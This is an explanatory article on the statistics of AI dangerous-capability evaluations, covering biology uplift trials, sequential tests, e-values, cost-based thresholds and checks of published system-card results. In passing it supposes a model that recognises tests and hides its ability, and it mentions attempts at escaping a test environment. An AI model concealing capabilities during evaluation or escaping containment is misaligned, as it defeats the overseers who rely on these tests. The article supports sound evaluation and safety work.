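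Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only 1 time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks, and a GPT-4 group that happened to include stronger biologists would tend to do better on all of them. Even if 1 in 32 were a valid p-value, the probability of no effect would be at least 23% under the bound, given even prior odds. Marcus also emphasized the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. A one-sided exact test on those counts gives a p-value of .17.

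Still, Marcus was right about the main point. A single test of total accuracy needs no correction if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data. OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose this test in advance, and it gave no p-value for it, so readers can't tell whether the result was closer to .049 or to .001. Both sides argued about whether the result was significant, but the p-value itself would have been more useful.

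Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants. He also pointed out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, however good they were, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

OpenAI had itself warned against relying on statistical significance. It wrote that many modern statistical methods try to limit false positives, but that in a test of dangerous capabilities a false negative may do much more harm. It read its own results as a sign that the research model may help experts find information about biological threats, which much of the press coverage left out.

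### What later trials found

GPT-4 is now outdated, and later trials have been larger or more realistic. In the most realistic, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked on harmless tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

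The team avoided OpenAI's problem by naming completion of the three core tasks as the one main outcome in advance. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), for a one-sided p-value of .759. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The result is weak evidence of no uplift, because with so few successes the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

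The team did not correct the p-values for the individual tasks, reasoning that each task tests a separate skill. That is reasonable for a reader interested only in cell culture, but a reader who scans the results for any sign of uplift is using an "any" rule. Cell culture had the best result, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (p = .059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was .025, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks.

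Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks, much as Marcus had asked OpenAI to do. Their Bayesian model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, but unlike a Bonferroni correction, it uses the results from each task to help estimate the effects on the others.

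Trials that used written questions and computer tasks found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight biology benchmarks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). An effect that large would remain significant after almost any correction. The models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so the tasks, rather than the statistics, probably explain most of the gap between the two studies.

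The laboratory trial might find more uplift if it were repeated today. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from its DNA assembly task. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 used both the right DNA fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The AI models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

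Developers still run small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a "small-N" trial that tested whether Beam helps a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, does. The trial was run as one input to the release decision.

### Looking before the test is finished

An evaluator can also create extra tests without meaning to, by checking the results as they come in. Suppose the evaluator calculates a p-value after 100, 200 and 300 items, and declares the model past the threshold as soon as one is at or below .05. For a model with a true score of exactly 50%, the chance of a false alarm is about 9%, compared with 4.7% for a single test after 300 items. Statisticians call this optional stopping. An evaluator who could keep adding items and retesting forever would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

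This mistake usually takes a milder form that looks innocent. A model gets 164 out of 300, the p-value is .059, and someone suggests running another 100 items to settle the matter. Nobody would have suggested more items if the model had got 165, because the p-value would then have been below .05.

An evaluator who knows in advance when the looks will come can correct for them by using a stricter significance level at each one. For three equally spaced looks, a level of about .023 each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%.

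Stopping early does not matter for a Bayes factor that compares two exact values, such as 50% and 60%, because the factor depends only on the answers and not on the evaluator's reason for stopping. Bayesians often say the same of Bayesian analysis in general, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, calls the general claim folklore and says that it holds only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

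### Sequential tests

Other methods let the evaluator check the results after every item. The oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator picks two exact hypotheses, say true scores of 50% and 60%, and keeps a running ratio of the probability of the answers so far if the true score is 60% to their probability if it is 50%. The ratio starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

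To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the model past the line if the ratio reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%), or not past it if the ratio falls to 1/19. If the true score is 50% or 60%, the test takes roughly 130 items on average, about half as many as a fixed test with the same error rates. If the true score is 55%, it takes about 210 on average, because the model's answers fit both hypotheses about equally well.

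A model that gets 165 of 300 items right has a ratio of 0.96, almost exactly its starting value of 1. With 177 right, the ratio is about 125, far above the boundary. The difference between the two results is much clearer from these ratios than from the p-values of .047 and .0011.

The savings matter because evaluations are expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian stopping method, calculates that running 200 tasks of 1,000 items each five times takes a million calls for a single model. But the items have to come in random order, because if the easy ones come first, a weak model can reach 19 before it is given a hard one.

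Wald's error guarantee also does not hold for every problem that looks similar. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses his test to stop sampling a model's answers to a question once one answer has a clear lead. The method works well in practice, but the guarantee does not hold here, so the paper adds a second stopping rule based on e-values.

### E-values, and why the bound does not supply them

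An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, explain it as the amount someone ends up with after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse for them if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of turning one dollar into 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would exceed one dollar.

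Wald's ratio is an e-value for the whole one-sided null, "at or below 50%", as well as for a true score of exactly 50%. If the true score is exactly 50%, each item multiplies the stake by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so the stake stays the same on average. If the true score is lower, the stake shrinks on average.

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the running stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses it to control errors under optional stopping. The evaluator can therefore look after every answer, stop when the budget runs out, or add another 100 items because the result was close, and the 5% limit still holds.

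A density from the family ξp^(ξ−1) gives a valid e-value only if the evaluator fixes ξ in advance. The Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound instead uses whichever ξ gives the strongest evidence against the null for the observed p-value, so its reciprocal is not a valid e-value. At p = .05, the smallest Bayes factor for the null is .407, and its reciprocal is 2.46. Vovk and Wang call the reciprocal an "overoptimistic upper bound" on what the family can achieve.

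The reciprocal does not meet the definition, because its average under the null hypothesis is infinite. If u is −ln p, that average includes the integral of 1/(e·u) from u = 1 to infinity, which is infinite. The reciprocal is also never below 1. If an evaluator tested a model in batches and multiplied the reciprocals, the product could never fall, and it would eventually pass 20 even for a model with a true score of exactly 50%.

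Vovk and Wang's repair is to average over all values of ξ from 0 to 1 instead of choosing the best. This gives a valid calibrator, meaning a function that turns any valid p-value into an e-value:

(1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

| p-value | Reciprocal of the bound (not an e-value) | Averaged calibrator (valid e-value) |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | 2.46 | 1.78 |
| .01 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| .0025 | 25 | 11 |
| .001 | 53 | 21 |

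Unlike the reciprocal, the calibrator can count in favor of the null hypothesis. A p-value of .5 gives 0.64, and multiplying by that reduces the evidence accumulated earlier against the null.

Converting a p-value to an e-value loses evidence, however. For 177 correct, the conversion gives an e-value of about 19, compared with 125 from the direct bet on 60%. The direct bet does so well partly because 60% was a good guess, and a bet on 75% would have given an e-value near zero. The calibrator is useful when only a published p-value is available, but an evaluator who will have the item-by-item answers should choose an alternative before seeing them and use the ratio.

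E-values also make some of the earlier corrections simpler. If each batch of items is independent of the last, the evaluator can multiply the e-values. If the results are related in an unknown way, such as ten set-ups on the same 300 items, the evaluator can average them, and the average is still an e-value for testing the claim that no set-up takes the model past the threshold. If one set-up gives 125 and the other nine give 1 each, the average is 13.4, which is short of 20. Averaging accounts for the nine failed attempts without any assumption about how they relate to the successful one.

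Uplift trials could use the same method. In a post on the lessons of the laboratory trial, METR (2026) proposes running such trials about every six months, and imagines a "continuous" trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. Checking an ordinary p-value after every group of participants would sooner or later produce a false alarm. With a running e-value, the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5% as long as no model gave any uplift. If it did reach 20, the researchers would still have to work out which model was responsible.

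## Setting the evidence required to declare a model past the threshold or to clear it

A developer can work out how much evidence to require from how bad a miss and a false alarm would each be. The conventional choices, a significance level of .05 and an e-value of 20, don't take this into account. When a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, the appropriate significance level is far from .05.

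### From costs to a cutoff probability

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs 20. Let P be the probability that the model is past the threshold, given everything the developer knows. Adding safeguards wastes 1 unit if the model is not past the threshold, so the expected cost is 1 − P. Leaving them off costs 20 units if it is past, so the expected cost is 20P. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

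20P > 1 − P, which means P > 1/21, or about 4.8%

If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + R). Nobody has measured R for a dangerous capability, but the cutoff is low for any plausible value. It is 17% if R is 5 and 1% if R is 100.

Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

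*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* divides the net benefit of treating a sick patient by the net harm of treating a healthy one, so R is lower when the treatment does less good. An AI developer should likewise count only the harm that its safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half of the total harm, a ratio of 20 becomes 10, and the cutoff rises to 9%.

### Why weak evidence can justify safeguards but not clearance

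Under the Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound, a p-value of .05 can change the odds by a factor of at most about 2.5. If a developer starts at even odds, a result that strong raises P from 50% to 71% when it points toward danger. When it points toward safety, it lowers P to 29%, which is still six times the cutoff. To clear the model, this developer needs evidence that divides the odds by 20.

A developer who starts with P at 2% can leave the safeguards off before the test. The same weak evidence of danger raises P to 4.9%, just enough to justify adding them.

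The asymmetry comes from the low cutoff, so it weakens when the developer already thinks danger is unlikely. If the developer starts with a 10% probability of danger, evidence that divides the odds by 2.2 is enough to clear the model. If the starting probability is one in a thousand, the odds have to rise fiftyfold before safeguards are justified, so the rule does not require them after every unusual result.

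For 165 correct answers, the full calculations put the probability that the model is not past the threshold at 4%, 46% or 62%, depending on the null hypothesis and the prior. Even the highest of these leaves a 38% chance that the model is past it, so a developer with a 20-to-1 cost ratio should add safeguards in all three cases.

### What a stricter level costs with 300 items

Lowering the cutoff from p ≤ .05 to p ≤ .001 raises the required score from 165 to 178 correct answers. The chance of detecting a model with a true score of 55% then falls from 52% to 7%. For a true score of 60%, it falls from 97% to 62%.

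To compare the costs, suppose a developer tests 100 models, half with a true score of 50% and half with a true score of 55%. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* calculates the expected cost of a rule by multiplying the rate of each error by its cost and adding the two. With a miss costing 20 units and a false alarm costing 1, the totals are:

| Rule for declaring a model past the threshold | False-alarm rate at 50% | Detects a 55% model | Detects a 60% model | Cost per 100 models |
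|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 178 or more correct (.001 level) | 0.07% | 7% | 62% | 927 |
| 173 or more (.005 level) | 0.5% | 19% | 81% | 808 |
| 165 or more (.05 level) | 4.7% | 52% | 97% | 479 |
| 143 or more | 81% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 45 |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The rule with the lowest expected loss is to declare a model past the capability threshold if it gets at least 143 right, even though 143 is below the score threshold. A score of 143 is about 18 times as probable from a 50% model as from a 55% model, and a score of 142 is about 22 times as probable. At even prior odds, the developer should not declare a model past the capability threshold when this ratio is above 20.

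The false-alarm rate is as high as 81% because this evaluation can do so little for such a developer. Adding safeguards to all 100 models without testing would mean a loss of 50 units, and the best use of the test reduces that loss by only 5. The test is more useful when fewer models are dangerous. If only 10 of the 100 models are at 55%, the loss is 90 units with safeguards on all 100 and 49 with a cutoff of 154. Testing at the .05 level gives a loss of 99, so it is worse than adding safeguards to every model without testing.

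The .05 level does better if the dangerous models are further past the threshold. If half the models are at 50% and half at 60%, its loss is 37 units, compared with 14 for the best cutoff, which is 158. The loss at the .001 level is still more than 380 units.

The same arithmetic can be reversed to find how much worse a false alarm must be than a miss for each significance level to be the right choice. For the even split between 50% and 55%, a cutoff of 165 is best if a false alarm is about 4 times as bad as a miss, 173 if it is about 20 times as bad, and 178 if it is 50 to 60 times as bad. A developer who tests at .005 to be careful is therefore acting as if a false alarm were much worse than a miss, which is the reverse of the assumption here.

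The factor of 4 comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed aiming for 80% power at the .05 level because he judged false alarms to be about four times as serious as misses (Lakens, 2019). That ratio may suit a psychology experiment. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the level that minimizes the combined probability of the two errors, or their combined harm. Even if both errors were equally bad, the best cutoff in the running example would be 158, which gives a level of about .19.

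A developer who wants both a strict significance level and few misses needs more items. For 80% power against a true score of 55%, an evaluation needs about 620 items at the .05 level, 1,170 at .005 and 1,540 at .001.

### The .005 proposal and the reply

*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known argument for a stricter level. It proposes replacing .05 with .005 for claims of new discoveries and calling results between the two "suggestive". In the running example, 165 to 172 correct would be suggestive, and 173 or more would be significant.

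They argue first that a two-sided p-value of .05 multiplies the odds against a precise null by only about 2.5 to 3.4, while .005 multiplies them by 14 to 26. Their second argument is that if only one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, at least a third of the significant findings at the .05 level will be false positives, however powerful the tests are. At .005, the minimum is 5%. They also point to attempts to repeat published psychology experiments, in which 50% of the original findings with p-values below .005 held up, compared with 24% of those between .005 and .05.

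In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) agree that a single p-value near .05 is weak evidence but reject a new universal significance level. They note that the figures of 14 to 26 hold only for a precise null and a two-sided test. This matters for a score threshold because the usual null is one-sided. They also ask whether the one-in-ten figure describes all hypotheses in science, those in one field, or those tested by one researcher. An AI developer has the same difficulty, because there is no agreed group of past models from which to estimate how often a new one is past a threshold.

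They add that the difference between 50% and 24% in the psychology results has a p-value of .015, so it is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Part of the difference could also exist because some researchers tried many analyses until one gave a p-value just below .05.

Keeping 80% power at the stricter level takes 70% more data for a two-sided test and 88% more for a one-sided test, as in the increase from 620 to 1,170 items. Lakens and colleagues prefer that researchers choose a level before collecting data and explain the choice, ideally by comparing costs and benefits.

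The two groups disagree less about safety decisions than about scientific journals. Benjamin and colleagues agree that the level should depend on how bad each error is relative to the other, and they say their proposal is about "standards of evidence, not standards for policy action". A false-positive share of one third is a serious problem for a scientific literature. But a developer for whom a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should accept up to 20 false alarms to catch one additional dangerous model, so a suggestive result is more than enough to justify safeguards.

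When developers justify their own significance level, however, a company that wants to release a model could find reasons for .001 as easily as a cautious one could find reasons for .20. The justification is useful only if the company publishes, before the test, the relative weight it gives to false alarms and missed dangers, so that outsiders can object to it.

### What the rejection ratio leaves out

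Bayarri and colleagues have a different proposal, which is to judge a planned test by its rejection ratio, the power divided by the significance level. The usual combination of 80% power and a .05 level gives 16 to 1, and they adopt that as the ordinary standard. They would raise it for surprising claims. Early studies of the links between genes and disease, for example, produced many findings that failed to replicate. A large British consortium then assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 for each link and a power of 50%, and it wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was real. The required level is

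.5 × (1/100,000) ÷ 10 = .0000005

The consortium reported 21 links under this rule, and later studies replicated nearly all of them.

On the 300-item test, using the actual false-alarm rates, the .05 level has a rejection ratio of 11 if the model's true score is 55% and 21 if it is 60%. The .05 level therefore meets the standard only for models well past the threshold. Bayarri and colleagues advise researchers to assume an effect that is too small rather than too large, which here means planning for 55%.

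By this measure, the stricter levels look excellent. At .001, the ratio against a 55% model is about 100, although the test would miss 93% of such models. The rejection ratio describes how far to trust a positive result, and a developer worried about misses also needs to know how far to trust a negative one. The matching figure is the chance of a non-significant result from a model at 50%, divided by the chance from a model past the line:

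| Level | Significant result multiplies the odds of being past the line by (true score 55% / 60%) | Non-significant result divides those odds by (true score 55% / 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | 11 / 21 | 2.0 / 28 |
| .005 | 41 / 175 | 1.2 / 5.3 |
| .001 | 100 / 850 | 1.1 / 2.6 |

A non-significant result at the .001 level provides almost no reassurance about a model whose true score might be 55%. A developer who starts with a 10% chance that the model is past the threshold needs to divide the odds by 2.2 before clearing it. A non-significant result at the .05 level falls just short of that for a true score of 55% but easily achieves it for 60%. A developer who has the exact score should use its Bayes factor instead.

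### Presuming that the model is past the threshold

When the null hypothesis is "the true score is at or below 50%", the model is treated as not past the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise, so a small or badly designed evaluation makes clearance more likely. The developer can reverse the null hypothesis to "the true score is at or above 50%" and clear the model only by rejecting it. Because 50% is the middle of the scale, the calculation mirrors the original. A score of 135 or lower has a p-value of .047 or less, while a score of 136 has a p-value of .059.

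At the .05 level, scores from 136 to 164 are inconclusive because they reject neither null hypothesis. A model with a true score of exactly 50% scores in that range about 91% of the time. The decision then depends entirely on the presumption. The developer releases the model without new safeguards if it is presumed safe until the test shows otherwise, and adds safeguards if it is presumed dangerous.

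The relative harm of the two possible errors can determine which presumption to use. If wrongly clearing a model is 20 times as harmful as adding unneeded safeguards, the developer should clear the model only when the probability that its true score is above 50% is less than 4.8%. With a flat prior, that probability is 4.2% after 135 correct answers and 5.3% after 136, so the developer should clear the model at 135 and add safeguards at 136, which matches the result of the reversed test. With the earlier prior centered on a predecessor's score of 45%, the developer could clear the model at 143.

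Under the reversed test, weak evidence makes it harder for the developer to clear a model. A model with a true score of 40% will get 135 or fewer right 97% of the time, but one with a true score of 45% will do so only 52% of the time. The developer can improve the odds of clearing either model by running a larger evaluation. Under the usual null, a larger evaluation is more likely to catch a dangerous model, so a developer eager to release has a reason to keep the evaluation small.

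Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop this approach in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026). They treat "the capability is absent" as a claim that the model's success rate is below a stated limit, and they derive exact tests and power curves for it. Applying these to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little power to support the policy claims based on them.

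They also propose Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. (Simes uses the same ranked limits as the Benjamini–Hochberg method.) A company needs such a correction if it announces each capability it has ruled out, but not if it releases a model only when every test clears the model.

### Leaving a margin

Even a score low enough to reject the reversed null shows only what the model did under the test conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish only lower bounds on ability, since a model that fails a task might succeed with a better prompt or in a different setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a large margin of safety when a developer argues that a model is incapable of something, because someone might later connect the model to better scaffolding, the software that lets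 it use tools and work in many steps. Shah and colleagues add that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so a margin also has to cover progress between tests.

Allowing a margin makes a model much harder to clear on a small test. If better scaffolding could add 5 percentage points, the developer should test against 45% instead of 50%, which lowers the highest score that clears the model from 135 to 120.

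The gap between the score threshold and the capability threshold can prevent clearance altogether. Suppose a model past the score threshold has a 50% chance of being past the capability threshold, and a model below the score threshold has a 3% chance. After 135 correct answers, the probability of being past the score threshold is 4.2%, but the probability of being past the capability threshold is

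.042 × .50 + .958 × .03 = 5.0%

This is above the 4.8% cutoff, so the developer should still add safeguards. Adding items to the evaluation could reduce the first term but not the 3%.

### No successes in 300 attempts

For some behaviors, a developer cares about success rates much lower than 50%. For example, an evaluator might make 300 attempts to get a model to break out of a secure test environment and see none succeed. That does not show that the success rate is zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be .99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

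*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formulas. The exact p-value for the claim that the rate is at least ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the matching 95% upper bound on the rate is

1 − .05^(1/n)

With no successes in 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. A single success would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

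A rate of 1% may be too high to be reassuring, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts with no successes.

A more sophisticated analysis can't do better with the same data. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that, among all procedures with at most n trials and the same false-clearance limit, the simple test that clears a model when it has few enough successes has the greatest power at every rate below the limit. (The proof lets the test clear some borderline results at random, so that it uses the full error allowance.)

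Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a sequential test can reduce the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent. It can't save trials over the shortest fixed test that clears a model only if every trial fails, because any rule that clears a model after fewer than 299 straight failures would clear a model with a 1% success rate more than 5% of the time. A sequential test can save trials compared with a larger fixed test that allows a few successes, or when the success-rate limit is well above zero.

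All these calculations assume independent attempts. If the 300 attempts consist of five tries at each of 60 tasks, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the evaluator has only 60 independent results. The upper bound then rises from 1% to 4.9%.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

The upper bound of 1% can be misread in the same way as a p-value, as meaning that there is less than a 5% chance that the rate is 1% or more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two rates and measuring the evidence in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds.

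Kaur compares an elevated rate of harmful outputs with an acceptable rate half as high. The main example uses 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, gives 3.8 bits of evidence against it and divides its odds by about 14. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, the same result gives only 0.04 bits and lowers the odds by less than 3%.

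With 300 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result divides the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by only 4.5. A developer who began at even odds would still have an 18% chance that the rate is 1%. The reduction is small because a clean result is fairly unusual even at 0.5%, where it happens 22% of the time, compared with 4.9% at 1%. For a 20-to-1 cost ratio, the developer would need clean results on 595 prompts to get below the cutoff.

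Kaur derives the sample size in the same way, from how bad each error would be. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer starting from even odds needs 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

These figures assume that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. If the acceptable rate is zero instead, 520 clean results provide 7.5 bits of evidence against a rate of 1%, about twice as much as before. Under the same assumption, 300 clean results lower the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 4.7%, just low enough to clear the model at 20 to 1. The conclusion about very rare harms still holds, because 520 clean results provide less than 0.1 bits of evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

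Kaur also finds that at a rate of 1% with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output, and presents this as a case in which a clean result outweighs an observed failure. As Kaur acknowledges, both results favor the safer hypothesis here. A model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one suggests a lower rate. The comparison therefore does not mean that a developer can offset a demonstrated dangerous ability with a clean set of prompts. Kaur treats a reproduced failure as answering a separate question, whether the model can produce the output at all.

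More skilled testing can be a better use of resources than more prompts. Suppose a red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated harm rate is 0.1%. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would together provide less evidence than that one. The evaluator can estimate the 90% by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, although Kaur finds that developers rarely report this rate. The rate for safe models is harder to estimate.

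The arithmetic also requires the campaigns to be independent. A hundred prompts count as one trial if an expert adapts each one to the last answer. Two independent failures by the first team would divide the odds by 81, enough to clear a model that started at even odds when the ratio is 20 to 1. But if a model recognizes tests and hides its ability, both campaigns may fail for that reason, and the second failure would then add almost no evidence.

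### Uplift trials and equivalence tests

It is also hard to show that an effect is absent in trials with human participants. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that these trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science because a miss is worse than a false alarm. They call for at least 95% power at the .05 level, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and equivalence tests whenever a result is not significant. They list past trials with as few as eight or ten people per group.

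The proposed 95% power would be a large improvement, but it would not put avoiding misses ahead of avoiding false alarms. It allows a 5% chance of each, and *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) describes equal rates as the natural choice for someone who considers the two errors equally bad. A developer who considers misses worse could accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. An evaluation needs about 1,080 items to distinguish true scores of 50% and 55% with a 5% rate for both errors. With about 1,000 items, it could have a 1% miss rate and a 20% false-alarm rate.

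Power also depends on the smallest effect the trial is designed to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. The largest figure in their table of past trials is 2.5. If 10% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 26 people in each group for 95% power to detect a fivefold increase, but about 270 to detect a doubling. The smaller trial would detect a doubling only about a quarter of the time, so a claim of 95% power means little unless the developer has justified the effect size.

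Lenient corrections for multiple comparisons suit a developer who will add safeguards if any measure shows uplift. They work better for detecting danger than for claiming safety. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly ask for both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

An equivalence test replaces "no significant difference" with a claim that the difference is smaller than a stated amount. It usually runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a large increase and one to reject a large decrease. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows why the stated amount matters. The group with AI had only 4 successes and the other group had 5, which puts a rough 95% upper bound on the uplift at 2.3 times. The trial therefore rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

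The 300-item test has the same limitation. Suppose a developer wants to show that an update left a model's true score within 5 points of 50%. At the .05 level, the developer has to reject both "45% or lower" and "55% or higher", which only a score of exactly 150 allows. An unchanged model would get that score less than 5% of the time. With a margin of 10 points, any score from 135 to 165 is enough, and an unchanged model would pass 93% of the time. A score of 165 would then be both significantly above 50% and equivalent to 50%, because it is evidence that the true score has risen and that the rise is less than 10 points.

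A developer concerned only about increases can drop the test for a large decrease. Any score of 150 or lower then rules out an increase of 5 points or more, and an unchanged model would pass 52% of the time.

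## Checking a published threshold decision

Developers who publish a threshold decision usually give a score, a cutoff and a conclusion, and leave readers to work out how much of the result could be due to chance. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is a good practice example because one of its results is one point above the cutoff and another is 36 points above.

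Anthropic calls its score thresholds "benchmarks of notable capability" and ties them to two capability thresholds. CB-1 is about known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 is about novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. These are the main automated results:

| Test | Capability threshold | Result | Score threshold | Disclosed sample size and uncertainty |
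|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 | No number of runs or interval in the text |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average | 95% interval on a chart, no number of questions |
| DNA screening evasion | CB-1 | 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 | 95% interval on a chart |
| RNA prediction and design | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of people | 75th percentile, then the best person | 8 attempts, 57 people, individual runs on a chart |

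### One point over the line

Nobody can calculate an exact p-value for the long virology tasks without knowing how many times the model attempted them and how much its scores varied. An auditor can still try a range of assumptions. This table supposes eight runs of each task, the number Anthropic used for the RNA test:

| Standard deviation between runs | p-value for 0.81 | p-value for 0.87 | Runs needed to make 0.81 significant at .05 |
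|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | .29 | .003 | About 70 |
| 10 points | .39 | .044 | About 270 |
| 20 points | .45 | .18 | About 1,080 |

The score of 0.81 is almost no evidence in any row. In the middle row, someone with a smooth, wide prior would still assign about a 39% chance to the model's long-run average on the task being at or below 0.80. The score of 0.87 could be strong or weak evidence, depending on a number that Anthropic did not publish but easily could have.

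An older result hints at how much these scores vary. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable, yet it scored seven points lower on the second task. The drop could come from luck, a change in the test set-up or a real loss of skill. Any of these is a reason not to make much of a one-point lead.

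More runs would also not show how the model does on other tasks of this kind. If the two tasks are a sample from a wider range of virology work, the sample size is two. The two task scores average four points above the threshold, and a t-test on them gives p = .20.

None of this would have changed the decision. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, so a score of 0.79 would almost certainly have led to the same safeguards. The one-point lead would matter much more at a company that added safeguards only after a model crossed the threshold.

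### Thirty-six points over the line

An auditor first needs the number of questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, but published counts differ. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party page that tracks AI benchmarks, gives 322. The Beam report gives 279 for the July 2026 release. Anthropic recently updated its own version and gives no count, so it makes sense to calculate with both 322 and 279.

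A model whose true score was 22.1% would have a standard error of 2.3 points with 322 questions and 2.5 points with 279. The observed 58% is more than 14 standard errors above 22.1% in either case, and the exact p-value is below 10⁻³⁵. Correcting for grouped questions and for uncertainty in the experts' average would raise the p-value. But the lead would stay significant at the .05 level until the total standard error reached about 22 points, so an auditor can skip those corrections here.

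Still, nobody should be as confident as 10⁻³⁵ suggests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some fault, such as leaked answers or an overly generous grader, could have produced a score near 58% by itself. That chance limits confidence that the model's true score is above the line, and adding questions with the same fault will not reduce the 1%.

The system card contains a mild example of such an effect. When Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' settings, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and with about 300 questions, chance could account for them. Shifts of this size are trivial compared with a lead of 36 points but could easily reverse a lead of one point.

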